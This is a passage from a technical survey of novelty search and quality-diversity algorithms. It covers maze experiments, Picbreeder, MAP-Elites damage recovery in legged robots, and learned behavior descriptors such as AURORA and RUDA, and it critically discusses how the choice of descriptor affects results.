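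Whether giving up the objective helped or hurt depended on what replaced it. Both the direction measure and the position measure keep the goal from misleading the search, but the novel behaviors found with the direction measure don't lead to anything useful.

This is awkward for quality-diversity search, because users often want variety that is unaligned with quality. A designer may want walking robots with different numbers of legs, although adding legs does not in itself make a robot walk better. Pugh, Soros and Stanley scored every collection by its variety in direction, whichever measure drove the search. Searching by direction produced better collections in the small maze, but searching by final position produced better ones in the hardest maze.

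One method combined the measures by rewarding robots for new final positions, for new patterns of direction, and for beating other robots with similar patterns. It was among the best at collecting the desired variety in all three mazes, but methods that used final position alone tended to be better at reaching the goal.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest testing whether a measure is aligned by running novelty search with it and checking whether the result beats a search for fitness. This test needs a definition of fitness, so the designer uses the objective to choose the measure, even if the search that follows does not use it. Alignment also depends on the task. If the aim were to face east for as long as possible, the direction measure would suit it well and final position would be nearly useless.

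### Images bred on Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures, provides a different kind of evidence against objectives. Users pick the images they find appealing from a set, and NEAT produces variations of them. Users can publish the results for others to build on. A small network encodes each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a shade of gray.

One lineage led to an image of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and the users who picked them weren't trying to make a skull.

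Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to find such images again by making them targets. They took six pictures from the site and used the same algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human users with a fitness function. It scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target in shades of gray and in the changes between neighboring pixels. Each run lasted 30,000 generations with a population of 150, ten times the population size on the site.

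| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that found it again |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The single success with the eye took 4,840 generations. The successful runs also produced bloated networks, which averaged about 26 connections for the crescent, against 7 in the original. Woolley and Stanley explain that the fitness function rewards small local repairs, so the network becomes a patchwork instead of capturing the structure of the whole picture.

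The algorithm had already produced all six images, so the failures can't mean that it is unable to. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simplest target and left only the connection strengths to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which is evidence against the more plausible explanation that the fitness function was poor. They add that a better measure of resemblance would make the search less likely to succeed, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye. This is a persuasive account of the eye's history, but they didn't test other measures.

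It is much less clear that the experiment supports searching without human aims, because people chose the parents in every generation on Picbreeder. The site as a whole had no fixed target, but its users had their own tastes, liked symmetry and could recognize a face or an insect in a few gray shapes. Woolley and Stanley themselves write that users reward structures that have meaning to them.

They reply that human insight can't explain the discoveries, because users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often get frustrated, and breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. This is good evidence that nobody steered towards the skull, but people still influenced the search, since someone who picks a crescent because it looks nice moves the search towards pictures that people like.

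Separating the two explanations would have required another comparison, in which a program selected images from the same networks for novelty under some fixed measure. If that had also produced skulls and butterflies, human taste would look unnecessary. Without it, the results show only that selecting for resemblance to a target is a bad way to find complicated images and that following people's changing preferences can work well.

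The test was also uneven, because Picbreeder's users could end up with any interesting image, while the automated search had to find one particular image chosen afterwards. Woolley and Stanley accept this and argue that the real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures rather than the skull. By that standard, human interest determines both which images breed and what counts as success.

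### Even coverage of a chosen space

Novelty search has no target, but Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space, so that each region receives candidates in proportion to its size. They checked their model on a classic novelty search experiment.

Where candidates are crowded, the distances between neighbors are small and the novelty score is low, so selection favors parents elsewhere. When a region has few candidates, the score there rises again and the population moves back. The algorithm cannot sample behaviors directly, and picking controllers at random would not spread the population in this way. If most random controllers drive straight into the nearest wall, most final positions will lie near that wall.

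Doncieux, Laflaquière and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, studied this movement in a toy problem, the hard maze, and a task in which a robot arm pushes a ball. They generated thousands of offspring from each population and measured how much of the behavior space the offspring covered and how evenly. Both measures stayed high under novelty search long after it had reached the edges of the space, and were lower under selection for fitness.

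In the maze and the arm task, the researchers also restarted the population and froze the set of earlier behaviors used to calculate novelty. Both figures dropped and stayed low, whereas they recovered quickly when the set kept updating. Constantly revising what counts as novel therefore seems to drive the even coverage.

For the choice of descriptor, the uniform-sampling result has a simple consequence. Once the search has settled into this pattern,

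chance that a candidate meets the goal ≈ size of the goal region / size of the reachable behavior space.

If the goal region takes up 1% of a walled maze, about one candidate in a hundred will land in it. If the maze is opened and robots can reach nine times as much space outside as inside, the figure drops to one in a thousand. This fits the poor results in the opened maze, although the theory describes only the long run, not how soon a search gets there.

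The designer sets these proportions by choosing the axes and their scales. Coverage that is uniform in x is uneven in x², so "uniform" has no meaning until the designer chooses a scale. If the descriptor leaves out what the goal depends on, the formula no longer applies, because no region of the behavior space corresponds to the goal. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot by its final orientation. A robot could cover that whole space by turning on the spot without exploring the maze.

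They defend covering the behavior space evenly as the best strategy when nobody knows which behaviors a future task will require, since no region then deserves more attention than another. But the space has to make sense for the kind of task the robot might face. In the arm experiment, they recorded the final position of the ball, not the arm, so two very different arm movements count as the same behavior if the ball stops in the same place. Not knowing where the ball should go may justify spreading the search evenly over ball positions, but they had to decide first that the ball's position was what mattered.

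### One measure for many goals

Defenders of novelty search can accept all this and still argue that a measure of behavior constrains a search far less than an objective does. Kistemaker and Whiteson, despite their criticism, point out that a designer has to know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the maze, the designer needs to know that position matters, but not which dead ends to avoid or that a good robot must first move away from the goal. This helps because, as the failed fitness searches show, a designer can easily get the "how" wrong.

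The same measure can also serve more than one goal. Lehman and Stanley note that any point in a maze could count as a robot's task. A fitness function for reaching the north-east corner is of little use to someone who wants a robot to reach the south-west corner, but a search for new final positions can serve both goals without specifying either corner.

The reply is convincing as long as the goals are of the kind that the measure describes. Final position serves an unlimited number of goals of the form "reach this point". It gives no help to someone who wants a robot that saves energy or moves smoothly, because the search does not reward differences in either. The unaligned direction measure shows how large this effect can be even when the task stays the same. (Some researchers learn the measure from a collection of tasks instead, as a later section describes.)

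A new behavior may also not be one that anyone wants. A robot that stops a few millimetres from where any earlier robot stopped has done something new, and a search in a maze can keep producing such results almost without end. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find these results underwhelming, even if the networks behind them became more and more complex. They leave the gap between complex behavior and interesting behavior to future research.

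## Robot damage recovery and how much the choice of descriptor mattered

An archive of varied gaits is useful for a walking robot that may lose a leg, because nobody knows in advance which gait the damaged robot will need. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built such an archive for the six-legged robot of the earlier examples. They then damaged the robot and let it search the archive for a gait that still worked, which usually took about a minute. In simulation, they also rebuilt the archive with other descriptors, including sets of measurements drawn at random from a list, and the robot recovered almost as well. This counts against the view that results depend heavily on a well-chosen descriptor.

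Engineers usually prepare a robot for damage by giving it sensors that diagnose the fault and a plan for each fault they can foresee. Cully and colleagues built a robot that needs neither. It detects only that it has slowed down, then tries other ways of moving, much as an injured animal works out how to limp.

### Building the map

The robot has six legs with three motors each. Six numbers control each leg by setting the size, timing and duty cycle of the movement at two of its joints. The third motor copies the second in reverse, which keeps the lower leg vertical. Each of the 36 numbers can take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits.

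Fitness was the distance the simulated robot covered in the required direction in five seconds. As in the earlier examples, the descriptor was each foot's contact time, rounded to the nearest 0.25. MAP-Elites ran 40 million simulated trials of the intact robot over two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 cells.

MAP-Elites' results depended on breeding new gaits from stored ones as well as sorting them into cells. In a comparison with 20 million trials per method, MAP-Elites filled 12,968 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s. Randomly generated controllers, sorted into the same grid, filled 8,624 cells and averaged 0.06 m/s.

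### Choosing what to try on the damaged robot

The map holds speeds for an intact robot, so many of its predictions are wrong once a leg breaks. The robot starts with the gait with the highest predicted speed, walks for five seconds and measures the distance with an onboard depth camera. If the gait is slower than predicted, the robot also lowers its predictions for similar gaits. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements and calculates the uncertainty of each estimate.

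After one trial, the rule for an untried gait is almost exactly

new prediction = old prediction + k(d) · (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait),

where d is the distance in behavior space between the untried gait and the tested one. The weight k(d) is 1 for gaits with the same descriptor and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart:

k(d) = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) · exp(−√5·d/ρ).

Cully and colleagues set ρ, which controls how far a test result affects predictions for other gaits, to 0.4. If the map predicts 0.40 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot walks at only 0.10 m/s, the predictions for similar gaits drop by a weighted share of the 0.30 m/s shortfall. A gait that differs from the tested one by 0.25 in the contact time of one leg has a weight of 0.75, so its prediction drops by about 0.23 m/s. A gait that differs only in keeping one leg in the air, when the tested gait kept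 that leg on the ground all the time, has a weight of 0.06, so its prediction drops by only 0.02 m/s. The robot will probably try something like this second gait next, even if the map originally predicted a slightly lower speed for it.

After several trials, the model corrects each gait's predicted speed using the prediction errors from all of them, with more weight on errors from nearby gaits. For each new trial, the robot picks the gait with the highest predicted speed plus 0.05 times the uncertainty. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted anywhere in the map, or after 20 trials.

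The descriptor therefore determines both which gaits survive while MAP-Elites builds the map and, later, which untried gaits count as similar to one that has failed. In one run with a missing middle leg, large areas of the map had high predicted speeds at first, but these areas disappeared as trials failed. Some of the fast gaits that remained were in cells where the missing leg would hardly have touched the ground. As in the four-gait example, these gaits had their own cells because the descriptor measures leg use.

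### Recovery speeds

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the results with a classic hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The speeds after the search are medians, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) |
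| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) |

The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials, or 24 seconds, and the repaired one needed 3.5 trials, or 29 seconds. Across the four kinds of damage, the median was 8 trials and 66 seconds, with most runs taking between 3 and 16 trials. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the 20-trial limit.

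The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline for damage recovery because it relies on all six legs. Outperforming it shows that the method works, but not which part is responsible.

### What the map contributes

Cully and colleagues replaced the parts of their method one at a time in simulation to see how much each one mattered. They removed each of the six legs in turn and ran every version 480 times. The table gives median speeds in m/s.

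| Version | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimization in the map, without its speed predictions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient (a local search) in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimization of the 36 raw parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on the 36 raw parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

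(Bayesian optimization is the general name for the loop described above, in which a model of past results chooses each new trial.)

Random picks from the map did much better than a search of the raw parameters, but the gap doesn't measure the value of recording leg contact. Every version with a map drew on 40 million simulated trials, while Bayesian optimization on the raw parameters started with only five random gaits. Random picks did well because nearly every gait in the map worked well on the intact robot. Any descriptor that produced a large and varied collection of fast gaits might have given a similar gap.

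The descriptor's second role is harder to isolate. Using distances in behavior space without the map's speed predictions gave 0.20 m/s, no better than the 0.21 m/s from random picks. The runs in which Cully and colleagues varied ρ are more informative. At ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a gait one cell away a weight of only 0.06, so a failed trial has almost no effect on other predictions and the robot tries gaits roughly in order of predicted speed.

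The median speed at that setting was 0.25 m/s, compared with 0.22 m/s at ρ = 0.8, where one trial noticeably changes the predictions for 80% of the map. But with ρ below 0.25, the search rarely finished within the 20 trials allowed. Judging similarity by the descriptor therefore seems to save trials more than it raises the final speed.

### Eleven descriptors and a random draw

Cully and colleagues tested the choice of descriptor most directly in an experiment in the supplement. They wrote 11 descriptors, including leg contact, and built eight maps with each, using 3 million trials per map instead of 40 million. They then tested the maps on the simulated robot by removing each leg in turn.

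Ten of the descriptors contained six numbers and one contained three, for 63 measurements in all. For a twelfth condition, the researchers drew six of the 63 at random to imitate a designer who picks measurements without insight into the problem. They built 20 maps this way.

| Descriptor | 5th percentile | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leg's time on the ground | 0.19 | 0.241 | 0.29 |
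| Deviation of the body from a straight, steady path | 0.14 | 0.241 | 0.31 |
| Force of each leg on the ground | 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.30 |
| Roll angle of each lower leg | 0.14 | 0.235 | 0.31 |
| Six measurements drawn at random | 0.14 | 0.232 | 0.30 |
| Each leg's share of the total force | 0.08 | 0.204 | 0.31 |

The other six descriptors recorded the body's tilt, its direction of movement from moment to moment, each leg's energy use, each leg's share of the total energy, and two more angles of the lower legs. Their medians were also within 0.04 m/s of the median for leg contact.

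Building the maps for longer improved speed in the damage test more than choosing leg contact over a random set of descriptors did. Replacing leg contact with a random set reduced speed by 0.009 m/s. The maps built with 40 million trials reached 0.26 m/s, about 0.02 m/s more than the leg-contact maps built with 3 million.

The descriptors differed much more in their slowest runs than in their median speeds. The slowest 5% of runs ended at or below 0.19 m/s with leg contact, 0.14 m/s with random sets, and 0.08 m/s with shares of the total force. The fastest runs were almost the same for all descriptors. A robot far from help breaks once and has to keep using the gait it finds, so the slow runs matter to its owner. Leg contact was the safest choice by that measure after 17 trials.

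Shares of force may have done worst because they must add up to one. No gait can put half the load on each of three legs, so many cells stay empty. Shares of energy have the same limitation but did better, so this can't be the full explanation.

With 150 trials, the differences shrank. Leg contact, the original choice, did well at 0.277 m/s, and the random sets reached 0.274, with the lower ends of their ranges at 0.24 and 0.21 respectively. The best descriptor on the researchers' list was now the force of each leg on the ground, at 0.299 (0.25 to 0.35), and the worst was the yaw angle of the lower legs, at 0.255.

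In a smaller test on the physical robot, 80 runs with a descriptor based on the body's tilt also gave much the same results as runs with leg contact, both on the undamaged robot and with one leg unpowered. Cully and colleagues conclude that the selection of measurements is "not critical to get good results", but add that a designer who knows which differences matter can improve on a random choice.

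### What the random sets had in common

The evidence supports that conclusion well for choices among the 63 measurements. But people wrote all 63 to describe how a robot walks, and 48 of them each describe a single leg. A random set of six contains four or five of those 48 on average, and fewer than one set in 10,000 contains none. Since the damage was always the loss of a leg, even a random set was likely to separate some gaits by how they used their legs.

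This explains only part of the result. The deviation descriptor measures only how far the body strays from a straight and steady path, not what individual legs do, yet its median equalled that of leg contact.

The size of the map probably helps. The four-gait example had only two cells, but a map with thousands of cells keeps gaits that sway and drift in thousands of ways, and many of these will also use their legs differently. The designer doesn't have to identify the difference that will matter, as long as the measured differences tend to correlate with it.

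Whatever the descriptor, every map used the same fitness function, five-second trial and controller. The controller repeats a smooth movement at each joint once a second, so almost every movement it produces is a kind of stepping. The researchers had therefore built their knowledge of walking into the system before anyone chose a descriptor.

All 12 conditions used measurements that had some bearing on walking. A stricter test would sort gaits by something arbitrary, such as the last digit of the sum of their 36 parameters. The robot might still recover fairly well, since random picks from the leg-contact map reached 0.21 m/s. But gaits in different cells would not necessarily walk differently. The map could fill with small variations on one fast gait, all of which would fail if the same leg were damaged, and each failed trial would lower the predictions for the wrong gaits.

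In the maze experiments with compass directions, searching with a poorly aligned measure did worse than searching for fitness alone. This experiment does not show how much a poorly aligned measure would hurt damage recovery.

### An arm with a two-number descriptor

Cully and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm, where the descriptor did cause problems. The arm had eight joints, moved in a plane and had to drop a ball into a bin. As with the 12-joint arm described earlier, the descriptor was the hand's final position, and fitness favored similar joint angles. After damage, the robot searched for a posture that brought its hand to the bin.

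The experiment covered 14 kinds of damage to the arm, with 15 runs for each. For 12 of them, every run came within 5 cm of the center of the bin, usually in fewer than 11 trials. For the other two, only 60% and 80% of runs got that close. In both cases, the map did not contain the postures that would have worked on the damaged arm, because they were too different from those that worked before the damage.

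Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which they chose for its simplicity and which "does not capture all of the important dimensions of variation". The archive could keep only one of the many postures that reach each place. Their finding that the choice of descriptor is not critical therefore holds for six-number descriptions of a gait, but not for every descriptor that seems natural for a task.

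### The controller mattered more

Two years later, the same four researchers used nearly the opposite words about the encoding of the controller. Tarapore and colleagues found that it "critically impacts" the quality of what MAP-Elites produces. They tested neural networks and other more elaborate controllers, including some that respond to sensors, whereas all earlier experiments with MAP-Elites had used a plain list of parameters.

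In *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (2025), Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues tested the method of Cully and colleagues on a simulated six-legged robot with one or two legs locked in a raised position. They compared five kinds of controller, using maps of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 cells and the same type of descriptor throughout. The table gives average QD-scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

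| Controller | Lowest and highest score across map sizes |
|---|---|
| Linked oscillators, with settings generated by a small network | 0.10–0.19 |
| Formulas for the path of each foot | 0.52–0.61 |
| A repeating signal per joint that restarts when the foot lands | 0.61–0.72 |
| Neural network with connections generated by another network | 0.65–0.75 |
| Neural network evolved connection by connection | 0.74–0.90 |

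The choice of controller affected the score far more than the size of the map, which changed it by at most 0.16 for any one controller. The two neural networks are the fairest comparison because both receive the same inputs, and the directly encoded one did better at every map size. This fits the earlier finding that direct encodings fill an archive more easily.

These scores are not comparable with the speeds in the descriptor experiment, which describe single gaits. The controllers also differ in more than their encoding, since only some of them respond to feedback from the robot. Still, a designer's time is probably better spent on choosing the controller than on refining the descriptor.

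The best controller also depends on how the robot recovers. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) describes an experiment with no map, in which evolution continued on the damaged six-legged robot for 10,000 generations. Of five encodings, the repeating signal that restarts when the foot lands gave the fastest recovery. In the tests by Pouroullis and colleagues, which used a map, the same type of controller ranked below both neural networks.

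How the search fills the map can matter less than the choice of descriptor. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) compared a version of the algorithm that improved only the fitness of its neural-network controllers with one that divided its effort between fitness and deliberate exploration of behavior space. Both maps led to similar recovery after damage to the joints. The first version did not deliberately search for new behaviors, but its grid still kept one controller per cell, so the descriptor preserved variety that the search had found by accident.

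### Recovery without a hand-coded map

A robot can also recover without a behavior descriptor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognize the type of damage from the difference between the robot's sensor readings and those of a simulated healthy robot. A single controller then takes the diagnosis as an extra input, so the robot needs only one trial.

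To train the first network, people have to list the possible kinds of damage. With two kinds per leg and at most two damaged legs, a six-legged robot has 1 + 12 + 60 = 73 classes, counting the undamaged one. People therefore choose which faults to expect instead of which gaits count as different. Cully and colleagues wanted to avoid having to list the faults.

Another way is to search the controller's parameters directly, which had worked badly in the 2014 experiment. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on simulated soft robots, each made of a five-by-five grid of blocks. After a fifth of the blocks that act as muscles stopped working, Bayesian optimization had nine trials to adjust the timing of the muscles, without a map or descriptor. It improved on the old gait for 69 of 75 bodies not used to develop the method, even when judged by the harder of two damage patterns. On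 average, the robots moved about five block widths farther than with the old gait.

Zhang's search probably succeeded where the earlier one failed because of where it started. It began with the gait the robot had used before the damage and tried variations of it, while the raw-parameter search by Cully and colleagues began with random gaits, most of which barely moved the robot. The damage in Zhang's test was also milder, since the dead blocks stayed in place. However, a further test that removed a tenth of all blocks gave similar results, with gains on 71 of 75 bodies.

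Zhang's experiment weakens the case that quick recovery requires a low-dimensional behavior space, at least when the old gait is still a useful starting point. The model still has to measure how closely untried settings resemble a failed one, which it does by comparing muscle timings.

Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, compared two ways of predicting how well gaits would work on a damaged, simulated six-legged robot. Both methods chose from the same 24 gaits and had at most ten trials. One was modeled on the approach of Cully and colleagues and used a hand-coded descriptor of seven numbers to judge how similar gaits were. The other used each gait's parameters and information about the damage to predict how the gait would perform over a longer run.

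The second method ended with gaits that scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and very poor outcomes were 28 percentage points less common. Both methods had the same gaits available, so the descriptor could affect only the predictions about them.

Four of the seven numbers described the pattern of foot contacts for the robot as a whole, such as the average size of the imbalance between left and right. The other three were the gait's period, stride length and foot clearance. A gait that favors the left legs and its mirror image have the same descriptor, although only one helps when a left leg breaks. The leg-contact descriptor of Cully and colleagues would have given the two gaits different values.

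But the two methods differed in many ways besides the descriptor. Kim's method had information about which leg was damaged and could stop early, and its cautious treatment of uncertain predictions was the best-supported reason for its success. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the descriptor.

Researchers have also let the robot learn its descriptor. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot for five hours in the real world while an encoder compressed readings such as joint angles and body height into two numbers, which served as the descriptor. After damage, the robot searched the resulting collection by the same kind of trial and error. The researchers compared it with a robot that had learned a single gait and, in simulation, with one that had learned eight nearly optimal gaits.

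The learned collection gave the best result for 5 of 9 kinds of simulated damage and 3 of 5 kinds of real damage, with only two runs for each kind of real damage. When whole legs failed in simulation, the eight nearly optimal gaits did better than the learned collection. Grillotti and colleagues explain that many of their robot's gaits relied on the same legs because one network produced them all.

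They also write that performance is "critically dependent" on which readings people feed into the encoder. They expect that without readings from the rear leg joints, the robot would learn less varied ways of using those legs and would cope worse when one of them broke. They did not test this. Such a test would have usefully complemented the random draws of Cully and colleagues, which hardly ever left out the legs altogether.

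## Descriptors learned from sensor data

Researchers can train an encoder on a robot's sensor readings and use its output as the descriptor, instead of writing a descriptor by hand. Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested one such algorithm, AURORA, in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, and later papers use it as a baseline.

In three simulated tasks, AURORA reached nearly as many different outcomes as a search with a hand-coded descriptor. Its solutions also varied in ways that the hand-coded descriptor did not measure. But people chose what the sensors recorded, and in all three tasks the recordings contained everything needed to calculate the hand-coded descriptor.

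### AURORA step by step

The encoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together without anyone labeling behaviors as similar or different. It compresses a long list of sensor readings into a short code, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the readings from that code. Training makes the approximation more accurate, so the code comes to hold the information that helps most in rebuilding the readings.

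AURORA uses an archive without a grid and repeats these steps:

1. Pick solutions from the archive, vary them and run them. Record the fitness and the sensor data of each, for example a picture from a camera above the robot.
2. Feed the sensor data to the encoder and use the code as the descriptor.
3. Store the solution if its code is farther than a distance l from every stored code, or if it improves on its nearest neighbor.
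4. Adjust l to keep the archive near a target size.
5. After rounds 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, train the encoder further on the sensor data of every solution in the archive. Then recompute all the stored descriptors.

The intervals between the encoder's training sessions grow because the archive changes most at the start. When Grillotti and Cully trained the encoder much less often, coverage fell, most noticeably for a six-legged robot.

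The user can't fix l in advance, because the scale of the codes changes from run to run and with every training session. The same two behaviors might be 0.5 apart in one run and 50 apart in the next. AURORA therefore updates l after each round:

new l = l · (1 + K · (archive size − target size)), with K = 0.000005.

The user chooses how many solutions to keep, and AURORA adjusts the threshold l, which sets how different they must be. If the target is 10,000 solutions and the archive holds 12,000, l grows by 1% per round. Every ten rounds, AURORA also empties the archive and adds the solutions back under the current threshold, which removes some that are too close together.

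A related algorithm, TAXONS, combines novelty search with an autoencoder that encodes the last camera picture of each trial (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space*). In each round, it chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to select for unusual codes or for pictures that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, which probably show something rare. TAXONS therefore has no fitness function or hand-coded descriptor. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) explains that with a camera, nobody has to track the objects whose positions novelty search would otherwise need.

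### Maze, six-legged robot and air hockey

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with the same algorithm using a hand-coded descriptor.

| Task | Sensor data | Hand-coded descriptor | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheeled robot drives through a maze | Picture from above at the end of the trial | Robot's final position | Low energy use |
| A six-legged robot walks for three seconds | Picture from above at the end of the trial | Robot's final position | Facing the way a circular path would leave it |
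| An arm pushes an air-hockey puck | Position of the puck every 0.1 seconds for five seconds | Puck's final position | Low energy use |

Each picture had 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colors), and each puck recording had 100. The encoder reduced each to ten numbers. The target size was 5,000 solutions for the six-legged robot and 10,000 for the other tasks, and Grillotti and Cully ran every version 20 times.

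Coverage was the number of cells that each archive reached in a 40 by 40 grid of final positions. AURORA came close to the hand-coded version in all three tasks. Its coverage grew faster than that of TAXONS and was significantly higher in air hockey. But on the six-legged robot, plain novelty search with the robot's final position as its descriptor covered substantially more cells than any other method.

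Grillotti and Cully also averaged the fitness of the best solution in each cell. On this measure, AURORA matched the hand-coded version in the maze and on the six-legged robot but did worse in air hockey. There, the hand-coded version could use its whole archive for efficient ways of sending the puck to different places, while AURORA's archive also held different routes to the same place.

Grillotti and Cully divided the air-hockey table into a 10-by-10 grid. For each square, they took all the stored shots that ended there and counted how many different squares the puck had crossed on the way. On average, AURORA's shots to a given square crossed more of the table, so their routes were more varied.

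The picture of the six-legged robot showed its legs and posture as well as its position. With codes of more than two numbers, AURORA found a wider range of final body tilts than the hand-coded version, and in some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back. Someone who thinks of walking as a way to get to different places would probably not have chosen body tilt as a descriptor.

### Scoring by hand-coded descriptors

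Grillotti and Cully write that the hand-coded descriptor can always be worked out from the sensor data in their tasks, and that this is why AURORA's coverage came so close to that of the hand-coded version. The coverage results show that an encoder can recover a measure people already had in mind, as long as they record the data needed to work it out. The experiments don't test the case where nobody knows what to record, which is where learning a descriptor would be most useful.

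An experiment by Paolo and colleagues suggests that recovering a position from 12,288 unlabelled numbers may be only a modest achievement in a maze. They ran novelty search on codes from an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The search covered the maze well, but it did less well with a four-legged robot and with an arm that pushed a cube. Only the robot moves in a picture of the maze, so almost any compression of the picture will depend on where the robot is.

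Scoring archives on a hand-coded grid makes sense because algorithms that learn different descriptors need a common measure, and each would have an advantage if scored in its own behavior space. AURORA had no access to the grid, so the scoring could not influence which solutions it kept.

A grid of final positions measures only variety in final position. Grillotti and Cully thought to test for variety in puck routes and body tilt as well. If the archives also varied in some way that nobody considered, the scores wouldn't show it.

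Paolo and colleagues call their grid the "ground-truth" outcome space. For the pushing task, it is a 50-by-50 grid of the cube's positions on the table. That name makes sense for a user who wants to move cubes, but the arm's movements are just as real as the cube's position.

### What people still choose

In the pushing task, Paolo and colleagues had the arm return to its starting position before the camera took the picture. Only the cube differs between pictures, so the descriptor ignores how the arm moved. Doncieux and colleagues also chose to describe the object rather than the arm's movement in their ball experiment, but they did so by writing the ball's position into the descriptor.

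They also assume that the last picture contains enough information to describe the whole trial, which is usually false for a walking robot. A picture taken after three seconds shows where the robot stopped and how its legs were placed, but not how long each foot had been on the ground. An encoder given only that picture can't reconstruct the leg-contact descriptor used in the damage-recovery experiments. Grillotti and Cully expect AURORA's results in a task of that kind to depend on whether the recording covers all the joints or only the feet.

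The training method also affects what the code keeps. Training commonly measures error as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings, which gives every pixel the same weight. If a ball takes up 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a picture, the code can omit the ball and 99.9% of the picture can still be rebuilt correctly.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, had a similar problem with pictures of a mobile robot. Only a small part of each picture contained useful information, and early pictures were too alike, so the trained model was biased. They solved this by removing pictures in which the robot's pixels overlapped too much, which required knowing that the robot was the part of the picture that mattered.

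Grillotti and Cully note that principal component analysis can also serve as the encoder. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so with other kinds of sensors, even the units can determine what the descriptor measures.

Suppose a recording contains two unrelated readings, the robot's final position in metres and its tilt in radians, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.25, so a code of one number records the tilt. If the engineer enters the position in centimetres, its variance becomes 400, and the code records the position instead. Rescaling both readings to the same spread removes the effect of the units, but it also treats the two as equally important. (A later section discusses proofs that unsupervised learning cannot do without assumptions.)

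The length of the code also matters. When Grillotti and Cully shortened it to two numbers, AURORA still reached a wide range of positions with the six-legged robot but found a narrower range of body tilts. The extra variety that the hand-coded descriptor missed therefore appeared only when someone chose a long enough code.

A learned descriptor can also depend partly on the order in which the search finds its solutions, which no one chooses. With two-number codes in the maze, the encoder sometimes placed two robots far apart in behavior space although they had stopped at nearly the same spot. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder from scratch on the same archive, its behavior space matched the maze much better.

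### Variety that nobody needs

AURORA fills its archive with behaviors that differ in any way the sensors record and the encoder keeps. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out that some of these behaviors are irrelevant and that the archive has limited space. For example, a robot that has to reach targets across a room gains little from storing hundreds of ways to roll onto its back.

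They therefore extended AURORA with a method called RUDA, which uses a task to decide where the archive should be densest. Every ten rounds, a program called the task solver tries to solve the task with the solutions in the archive. RUDA saves the solutions that the program used in a list of up to 200, where new entries gradually replace old ones. It then stretches behavior space around the entries in this list:

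relevance = 1 / (average distance to the 15 nearest useful solutions)

stretched distance = relevance × ordinary distance.

Suppose two new gaits are each 0.1 from their nearest neighbors in the archive, measured in the original behavior space, and the threshold l is 0.15. The first gait is on average 0.5 from the useful solutions, so its relevance is 2 and its stretched distance is 0.2, which is enough for it to enter the archive. The second is on average 4 away, so its relevance is 0.25 and its stretched distance is 0.025, and it counts as a near-copy of its neighbor. A gait's similarity to useful solutions can therefore determine whether it counts as different enough to add.

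Grillotti and Cully tested RUDA on a simulated six-legged robot in three tasks. The sensor data consisted of joint angles and the body's position and orientation, recorded ten times a second for three seconds.

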